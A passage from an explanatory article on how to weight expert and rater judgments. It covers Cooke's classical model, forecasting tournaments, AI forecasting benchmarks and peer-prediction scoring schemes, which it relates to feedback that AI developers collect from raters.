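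Most experts do badly on the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, which fits the overconfidence that McBride and colleagues found among ecologists. Hanea and Nane examined three combined forecasts from each of 74 studies, one weighted equally and two weighted by performance, and only 6.7% of them were below 0.05. Combining forecasts thus fixes much of the problem, even with equal weights.

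The usual evidence for unequal weights once came from testing them on the same seed questions used to set them. This is a weak test because it favors those weights, as did the comparison with citation weights on nuclear panels. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore also tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. They used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, including the original 33.

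| Test | Studies in which performance weights beat equal weights | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| 33 studies, same questions | 32 | 3.36 |
| 33 studies, held-out questions | 26 | 1.44 |
| 49 studies, held-out questions | 42 | 1.63 |

If the two methods were equally good, a result as strong as 26 out of 33 would occur with a probability of about 0.001. The advantage is real, but much smaller than the first test suggested.

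The combined score is statistical accuracy times information, and the gain came entirely from information. In the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the 33 studies, the information score was about twice as high with performance weights, which corresponds to intervals roughly half as wide. An organiser therefore has a reason to prefer performance weights if the equally weighted intervals are too wide to be useful, but not if the only concern is how often the intervals contain the truth.

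Cooke and colleagues also looked at single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted forecast's and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted forecast's. The ratio of these figures suggests that performance weights reduced errors by only about 11% compared with equal weights. The larger gain came from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging their whole distributions. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200 with either kind of weights.

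Performance weights can only help if some experts are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, which created imaginary experts with a random mix of good and bad answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If differences between experts were only luck, the real experts' average statistical accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three panels. It did so in 20. By their estimate, the differences may be only luck in about a fifth of panels. The shuffling doesn't show that the differences last, since someone who was tired that day might do badly on every question, but it does resolve the doubt about the Burgman workshops by showing that even short tests usually measure more than luck.

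### Lin and Cheng's leave-one-out test

Cooke co-wrote both papers with held-out tests, so independent results matter. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the missing question. The performance-weighted forecast scored much lower than when it was tested on the same questions used to set its weights, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. Both methods did significantly better than relying on the best expert alone. Lin and Cheng concluded that preparing seed questions might not be worthwhile.

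Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They give the example of two experts who predict coin tosses. One says that heads has a probability of 0.8, the other says 0.2, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If each expert's weight depends on how probable they made the results, both get half, and the combined forecast is a sensible 0.5. Now leave out one tails. The remaining tosses include more heads, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined probability of tails falls to

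0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

just as the test asks for a prediction of a toss that landed tails. The same thing happens in reverse with each heads. Over ten tosses, the test makes the forecast look about 87 times worse than the original one, because (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ is about 0.0115.

The example shows that the bias is real, but not how large it was in Lin and Cheng's data. It also shows that the weights are fragile, since one toss changes them fourfold, which ideally wouldn't happen under a fair method. Colson and Cooke say that in real panels, removing one seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more.

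Cooke also complains that many of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the published results for the same studies. In six of 28 cases, it was impossible to tell which study they had used. These discrepancies are in Lin and Cheng's 2008 paper, which found performance weights significantly better on left-out questions. The discrepancies are a reason to distrust their calculations in general, but don't explain the less favourable 2009 result. The later tests on 20% of the questions are better evidence because they use more recent studies and code that the researchers checked against the standard software.

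### Which seed questions, and how many?

The model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane therefore want seeds to come from the same field as the target questions and have exactly the same format. The best seeds are predictions in that field whose answers will appear soon after the exercise. For example, if the target question is what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a seed could be about a figure in a report due next month. Questions about past data that experts haven't seen are usually acceptable, while past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

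Sometimes no seed questions closely match the targets. In one study of a parasite that had just appeared in an oyster species for the first time, the organisers had to ask about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can transfer their knowledge between neighbouring fields. The format of the questions can matter as much as their subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. Seed questions should also require the same kind of reasoning under uncertainty as the targets, which rules out a pure memory test.

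Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for an exercise with up to 35 target questions. With only ten seed questions, the chi-square curve is a poor approximation, and small differences in p-values mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers were identical except that one got four middle estimates exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 for statistical accuracy, and the other scored 0.83. They warn against concluding from such scores that one expert is much better than the other.

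The weighting formula, however, treats such differences as meaningful. An expert with perfectly accurate probabilities is about equally likely to get any p-value from 0 to 1. If two such experts answer separate sets of questions, the chance that one gets a statistical accuracy at least three times the other's is therefore about one in three. The model is much better at removing clearly overconfident experts than at ranking the rest.

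Colson and Cooke found almost no correlation between the number of seed questions and the advantage of performance weights on held-out questions. More seed questions should help, but the range of 7 to 17 may have been too narrow to show it. The quality of the best expert mattered more, since unequal weights can't do much for a panel without good forecasters. In the 49 studies, the typical score ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was lower.

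### Cost, and discussion as an alternative

Writing good seed questions takes time and knowledge of the field. For the ice-sheet study, the organisers spent longer agreeing on the best set than producing candidate questions. Cooke and colleagues think an even bigger obstacle is finding analysts who understand the statistics and can explain them to experts and decision-makers.

Hemming and colleagues tried the method on their Great Barrier Reef experts, who had worked in eight groups to predict the results of 13 future measurements. Although the reef is closely monitored, the researchers struggled to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months. The typical group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with two versions of performance weights that choose the best cut-off. Statistical accuracy was the same, and the gain came from narrower forecasts,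 as in the larger studies. The researchers tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them, so even this modest gain is probably overstated. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the benefit justifies the effort, and note that it may for something as valuable as the Great Lakes fisheries.

Letting experts talk to each other might be an easier way to improve their answers. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) examined both weighting and discussion with data from a US forecasting tournament. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten estimated the probabilities of political, economic and military events. They answered alone, discussed each other's answers online, and then answered again in private.

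Only one year had enough data to calculate classical-model weights, and only for a group who had done well the year before. The weights improved that group's Brier score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was a hard test because weighting has less room to improve the result when everyone is already good. Most participants' scores improved after discussion, and those who posted more comments and read more shared material had better scores overall.

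Neither result shows which option is better. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the question may have been enough to improve the answers. The active participants may simply have been keener. Organisers can use both methods by calculating weights from the private answers that follow a discussion. Hanea and colleagues recommend against making the group reach a consensus, which can hide real disagreement and encourage groupthink.

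### Agreement is a poor substitute for a test

If seed questions are expensive, organisers may instead trust a panel because its members agree. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) tested whether agreement indicates accuracy, using 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 questions with known answers. In one analysis, he counted two experts as agreeing on a question if their 90% intervals both contained the true value or both missed it. He then checked whether the experts who agreed most with the rest of their panel were also the most statistically accurate.

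The experts who agreed most with their panel were the most accurate in some panels and the least accurate in others. The average correlation between agreement and accuracy over all panels was −0.08, practically zero. The direction depended on how accurate the panel was overall. Most people's intervals in an accurate panel contain the truth, so siding with the majority is a good sign, but when most intervals miss, a dissenter is more likely to be right. Agreement is therefore useful evidence about individuals only if the organisers already know that the panel is good.

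In panels where more experts erred in the same direction, the experts' statistical accuracy tended to be lower, but the average of their middle estimates tended to be closer to the truth. Cooke concludes that expert agreement doesn't predict panel performance. This is a reason for caution about treating high inter-rater agreement as proof of quality, or dropping the labels furthest from the rest, as Nvidia's team does. The parallel isn't exact, because Cooke's measures of agreement, unlike inter-rater agreement, use the true answers.

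### What AI developers would have to collect

To use the classical model on AI feedback, a developer would first need seed comparisons that resemble the real ones. If raters mostly compare long medical answers, a question about the president of South Africa would be a poor seed, even though its answer is certain. The seeds should contain errors as subtle as those in the ordinary work, and raters should judge them on the same screen and in the same format. Good seeds are hardest to find where expert raters are most valuable, because developers often pay for experts when nobody has a reliable answer. One solution is to use questions that will be answered later, such as how an experiment still in progress will turn out.

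Raters would also have to state their uncertainty. For a task with a numerical answer, such as predicting how many of 1,000 tests a program will pass, a rater could give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For an ordinary comparison, the rater could state the probability that answer A is the correct one, perhaps by choosing from bins such as 60%, 70% or 80%. Cooke proposed a version of the model for such questions, but Hanea and Nane say it has had few applications and needs many more seed questions.

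Suppose, for example, a rater is right only 80% of the time when reporting 90% confidence. The same kind of test, applied to right and wrong answers, would typically need more than 40 seed questions answered at that confidence level before the p-value fell below 0.05. Other confidence levels would need their own seed questions.

For a rater who judges 2,000 pairs, 100 hidden seeds would add 5% to the work. But in Nvidia's dataset, the average rater judged only about 20 to 30 pairs, so even 20 seeds would nearly double the work. A developer who wants to weight raters this way would therefore do better to hire fewer people and give each more pairs to judge.

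## Forecasting tournaments: track records on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Cooke's seed questions come from the same field as the questions the organisers need answered, and most panels answer fewer than 20 of them. Forecasting tournaments follow thousands of people through hundreds of questions over several years, so they can show how long a person's accuracy lasts and how far it carries over to other subjects.

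In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts were no more accurate than someone who gives each outcome a one-third chance, and simple rules that projected recent trends beat almost all of them. A doctorate or long experience made little difference, and specialists were barely more accurate on their own subject than on others. However, experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

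### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on questions like those its analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. Five university groups competed for the best Brier score. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers started the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which relied on volunteers.

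*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the most accurate of these volunteers did well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, were open-minded, took longer over their answers and revised them more often. Training in probability and working in a team also improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues assigned people to training and teams at random, so these two benefits can't be explained simply by keener people choosing to take part. The project measured political knowledge with a test rather than inferring it from degrees.

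Individual skill was fairly stable from year to year. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used several seasons of tournament data and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 between a forecaster's accuracy in one season and in the next. Past accuracy correlated at only 0.12 to 0.14 with the accuracy of single forecasts, because a single forecast's score depends mostly on luck and on the question.

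These two results suggest how long a test has to be. If both reflect the same lasting skill and all other variation is independent error, skill accounts for only about 2% of the variation in single scores. Two separate records would then need roughly 95 forecasts each to correlate at 0.7, while two records of ten forecasts would correlate at about 0.2. Golden questions with a definite error to find are probably less noisy than political forecasts, but a rater's results on ten of them may still be mostly luck.

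After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Some of their first-year success must have been luck. If accuracy follows a bell curve and correlates at 0.7 between years, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the first year and should fall to about 1.7 in the next. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row. The elite teams may explain part of that. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", so their record may overstate what they would achieve alone.

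The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a popular misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, because the result behind that claim concerned a forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts. The review found surprisingly few studies that compare generalists with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

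### What the group would lose without someone

A forecaster's average score gives no extra credit for knowing something that others don't. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed instead measuring a forecaster's contribution, which is how much worse the group's average forecast would have been without that person.

On their scale, a yes-or-no forecast scores 100 minus 100 times its Brier loss, so a perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of 50% gets 75. Let Sᵢ be the score of the group's average forecast on question i, and Sᵢ⁻ʲ its score when forecaster j is left out. If j answered Nⱼ questions, j's contribution is

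Cⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁻ʲ).

Forecasters whose contribution is zero or negative get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to their contribution.

Suppose nine forecasters give an event a 20% chance, a tenth gives it 60%, and it happens. The average forecast is 24%, which scores 42.2. Without the tenth forecaster it would be 20%, which scores 36, so the tenth forecaster contributed 6.2 points. Nvidia's filter would have discarded that forecaster's 60%. If all ten say 90% and the event happens, each gets an excellent score of 99 but contributes nothing, because removing any one of them would not change the average.

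Contribution is not a proper score, though. A forecaster who wants a high contribution does best by moving the group's average as close as possible to the probability they believe. If nine forecasters average 60% and a tenth believes 70%, the tenth should therefore report 100%, which raises the average only to 64%. Organisers could avoid this by rewarding forecasters for their own Brier scores and using contributions only to set weights.

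Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers forecast whichever events they liked. They analysed the 420 people who had answered at least 10 of 104 questions, and calculated the weights for each question using only the other questions. The equally weighted average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average 88.3, which closes 28% of the gap to 100. About 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to include and the rest from giving them unequal weights. Education, forecasting experience and self-rated knowledge correlated only weakly with contribution.

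Weighting people by their past scores gave 77.4, which is worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen point out that people's forecasts tend to be highly correlated, so nearly everyone does well or badly on the same questions, and past scores hardly separate the informed from the rest.

These tests left out one question at a time, the procedure that Colson and Cooke criticise. Budescu and Chen also ran a test on 90 newer questions, using weights calculated only from earlier ones. Contribution weights raised the score from 83.6 to 87.9 and did better than equal weights on 71 of the 90.

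In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues repeated the comparison with two years of data from the project. The table uses the same scale.

| Group | Equal weights | Weights from past scores | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13: alone, untrained | 88.0 | 90.7 | 94.1 |
| 2012–13: alone, trained | 90.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 |
| 2012–13: in teams, untrained | 90.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
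| 2012–13: in teams, trained | 93.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| 2013–14: alone, untrained | 89.8 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| 2013–14: alone, trained | 90.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 2013–14: in teams, no coach | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| 2013–14: in teams with a coach | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

This time, weighting by past scores helped. Among people who worked alone, it closed 18% to 24% of the gap to 100. In teams, it closed almost 30% of the gap in the first year and hardly any of it in the second, when the teams were already very accurate. Contribution weights scored highest in all eight groups.

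Teamwork helped about as much as weighting. In 2012–13, untrained people in teams scored 90.8 with equal weights, while untrained people working alone scored 90.7 with weights based on past scores. Because the project assigned people to teams at random, this is stronger evidence that discussion helps than the improvements Hanea and colleagues observed without controls.

### From one subject to a neighbouring one

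Budescu and Chen also calculated contributions separately for business, economics, military affairs, policy and politics. People who helped the group on one subject tended to help on the others. The link was strongest among military, policy and political questions, which suggests a general skill in geopolitics. Economics was the hardest subject. Even when the weights were earned on economic questions, they lowered the score on the newer questions from 83.7 to 78.6, although with only 16 questions this may be chance.

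Budescu and Chen ran a narrower test on professional economists, using 52 quarters of forecasts that 90 of them gave the European Central Bank. Each forecast assigned probabilities to different levels of inflation and growth. Weights based on earlier years improved the inflation forecasts somewhat. But only 27% of the forecasters made a positive contribution on both inflation and growth, while 41% did so on just one. If the two skills were unrelated, that share would have been about 50%, so a good record on inflation was only weak evidence of skill on growth.

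The forecasters may have had little skill at predicting growth. Even with contribution weights, the growth forecasts scored 54.5, while spreading the probability evenly over all seven ranges would have scored 57.2. When nobody can forecast something, track records on it are mostly noise and will not correlate with anything else.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tested superforecasters on questions much further from the ones that had earned them the title. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other threats. Williams and the institute count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute switches the two numbers in another post, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so the first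 count must be right.

The superforecasters had earned their status in the Good Judgment Project or in later short-run tournaments. The experts had looser credentials, as the institute recruited them from university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They were not a typical sample of their professions. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which has long worried about such risks.

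Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on those questions.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The largest gap between groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 57th percentile, and it was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Choosing people by credentials therefore worked about as well as choosing them by track record, and both worked much better than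 using neither.

Combining forecasts mattered more for accuracy than which group they came from. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's first study had a similar result, but many of the questions here were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

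The groups tied overall, but results differed widely between subjects. The next table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
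| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group thought any of these outcomes more likely than not, but the experts gave them higher probabilities. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

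### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's main purpose was to learn about the distant future, where no one can check the answers. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument.

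The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-run questions didn't show whose long-run risk estimates to believe. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the participants by short-run accuracy would therefore leave the combined risk estimate roughly unchanged. Forecasters who were accurate in the short run may still be better judges of the year 2100, but these data can't confirm that.

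One reason is that the two camps hardly disagreed about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Two people who give the same answers to the seed questions will get the same scores, however much they differ on the target question. The organisers would need short-run questions on which the two camps make different forecasts, and these seem hard to write. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

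### Who foresaw recent AI progress

The superforecasters' low expectations for AI were part of a pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI tests. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters from another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' calibration improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

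The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters give similar forecasts on most questions, but where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. The experts were also too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new model scored 33%.

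Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of this panel, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some from the panel, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panellists made, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

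Todd published this score in October, but some of the forecasts ran to December. Forecasts of slow progress were therefore easier to prove wrong by then than forecasts of fast progress. If AI passes someone's end-of-year figure in April, the forecast was clearly too low, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the year ends. The misses on FrontierMath and revenue are too large for this timing to explain, but the general ranking could still shift a little.

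Expertise in AI did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

A more junior group did much better on other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and followers of its publisher on social media. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact on a test of AI research tasks,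 but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Although they expected very fast progress, they forecast annualised revenue of $16 billion for the leading companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

The simplest explanation is that they knew less about AI. The four AI results from the Persuasion Tournament and the forecasts of the 421 enthusiasts fit this. The enthusiasts' success was not just due to optimism, since people in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. But climate experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology, and the AI researchers who answered "2054" certainly did not lack knowledge. Familiarity with the latest trends may be what helps. Todd attributes many of his own errors to doubting that a speed-up which began in 2024 would last. He also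 misread test scores, and later realised that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

If knowledge is the problem, an organiser should measure raters separately in each subject. A record in another subject would still be somewhat informative, as the correlations between politics and military affairs show, but less so the further apart the subjects are.

Another possibility is that superforecasters rely on base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. In the Persuasion Tournament they expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI, so the same habit could account for both results. A forecaster who gives every dramatic change a 5% chance has an expected Brier loss of 0.05 in a field where 5% of such changes happen,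 far better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. In a field where half of them happen, the forecaster's expected loss rises to 0.45, which is worse than 0.25.

Something similar could happen with raters who check AI answers. If 5% of the golden questions contain an error, a rater who approves everything is right 95% of the time on them, but only half the time on a batch where half the answers are wrong. To prevent this, a developer can include many faulty answers among the golden questions and score raters separately on faulty and sound ones. Telling raters their results may not correct the problem, since the superforecasters in Steinhardt's experiment were still too cautious a year later.

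The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because there were few questions and they were closely related. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If nothing else mattered, the four results count as one, and favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. That is reason to lean towards the experts on AI, but not to ignore the superforecasters. Todd's later results and Steinhardt's earlier ones make luck a less likely explanation, but they too come from a period when AI kept improving quickly, and the more cautious forecasters would look better if progress stalled.

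Likewise, twenty golden questions about one drug are worth much less than twenty about different drugs, because a rater who has misunderstood the drug may get all of them wrong. Keeping the weights close to equal is safer when an organiser has only a few related results, or results from another subject.

### AI systems with a track record

AI systems, which have no credentials, can now match superforecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) created an ongoing test for AI forecasters in *ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

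Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The project's own experiments had shown how much teams help. It also says that the professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat AI models by a large margin, and that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they see. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

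In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' scores with the market price's. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to beating it convincingly, and Cassi's margin was slightly larger. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so copying can't explain why Cassi's system matched them. However, the superforecasters' score rests on only 57 market questions, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

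A developer can give an AI rater the same golden questions as a human rater and set its weight the same way. If raters can see a hint, such as another model's verdict, the developer should compare each rater's score with the score a rater would get by copying the hint.

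## Peer prediction: scoring raters when no answer is known

Peer prediction scores raters without an answer key, by how well each rater's report predicts what other raters report. Golden questions need a key, but much of the feedback that AI developers buy is on questions that don't have one. For example, there is no official answer to which of two essays is clearer, and checking a long legal argument can cost more than collecting twenty opinions about it.

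In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction for reviews of products, online sellers and research papers. They proposed it because reviewers gain nothing from putting effort into a review and may leave out bad news to be nice or to avoid retaliation.

### Turning a report into a prediction

The simplest scheme would pay raters for agreeing with each other, but it can give them a reason to lie. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers, and a bad one still pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If a website pays buyers for agreeing, the disappointed buyer does best by claiming to be satisfied.

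Under peer prediction, raters only have to report their experience. The organiser picks another rater as a reference and uses each report to calculate how likely the reference rater is to give each possible answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability calculated for the reference rater's actual answer. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so raters do best by reporting what they really saw. The disappointed buyer now expects −0.69 points for an honest report and about −0.75 for a false one.

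A simpler example shows the sums in full. Two raters check whether an AI's answer is good or bad, and both are equally likely. Each rater independently sees the true quality with probability 0.8. They see the same thing if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organiser therefore treats a report of "bad" as a 68% prediction that the other rater will also say "bad". If a rater saw "bad" and the other rater is honest, the expected scores are

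honest report: 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.63

false report: 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.90.

A rater who guesses without reading the answer expects a score of −0.76, so reading it raises the expected score by about 0.14 points. The organiser can multiply all scores by the same positive number and add a constant without changing which report is best for the rater. If a rater values the effort of reading carefully at 10 cents, the organiser must pay at least 74 cents per point to make reading worthwhile.

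The organiser needs to know a lot for this to work, including how often answers are good and how often raters see the truth. The raters must also share these beliefs.

### When everyone says "good"

Honesty is the best choice only if the reference rater is honest too. Suppose all raters call every answer good. Each then scores ln 0.68 = −0.39, which is better than the −0.63 that honest raters expect, and anyone who reports "bad" gets −1.14. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change, but the reports contain no information.

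Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* suggests that one participant whom everyone knows to be honest may be enough to make people expect honesty, but that depends on how the organiser picks reference raters. In the example, if dishonest raters always say "good", someone who saw "bad" gains by reporting it only if the reference rater has at least a 74% chance of being honest. One honest person in a pool of 100 isn't enough to reach that threshold if the organiser picks references at random. The organiser could instead score everyone against the trusted rater on items that the others can't identify. These items work much like golden questions, but use a trusted opinion instead of a known answer.

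Later mechanisms make the uninformative equilibrium less attractive by comparing agreement on the same item with agreement on different items. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2016 called correlated agreement. In the two-answer case, raters gain a point if their answer matches a peer's answer to the same item, and lose a point if it matches the peer's answer to a different item. Honest raters in the example agree on the same item 68% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, so they score 0.18 points on average. If everyone always says "good", their answers always match in both cases and they score zero.

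Correlated agreement also helps when most answers are good. If nine answers in ten are good, an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.8 says "good" 74% of the time. A rater who approves everything therefore matches an honest peer on 74% of items, while another honest rater matches on only 68%. Under correlated agreement, the rater who approves everything still scores zero and the honest rater scores about 0.06. Because that is only about a third of the earlier 0.18, the organiser needs roughly eight times as many items to tell careful raters from careless ones.

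Correlated agreement doesn't prevent raters from coordinating on something irrelevant. Suppose they all choose the longer of two answers, and the longer one is equally likely to be on the left or the right. They agree on every item but on only half of the mismatched pairs, so they score 0.5, nearly three times as much as honest raters. Many people might think of this shortcut independently, so raters don't need to conspire to use it.

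### The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how raters' answers are related. People answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* explains that these predictions reveal what people know about others' knowledge.

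One part of the score is for the person's answer, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave that answer to the share the group predicted. The other part is for the person's own prediction, and is zero if the prediction was perfect and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes and predict that 80% of people will say yes. Forty say no but predict that 70% will say yes, because they know the mistake is common. Prelec takes the geometric mean of the predictions, which is 75.8% for "yes" and 23.5% for "no".

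| Answer | People | Predicted share of "yes" | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 80% | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
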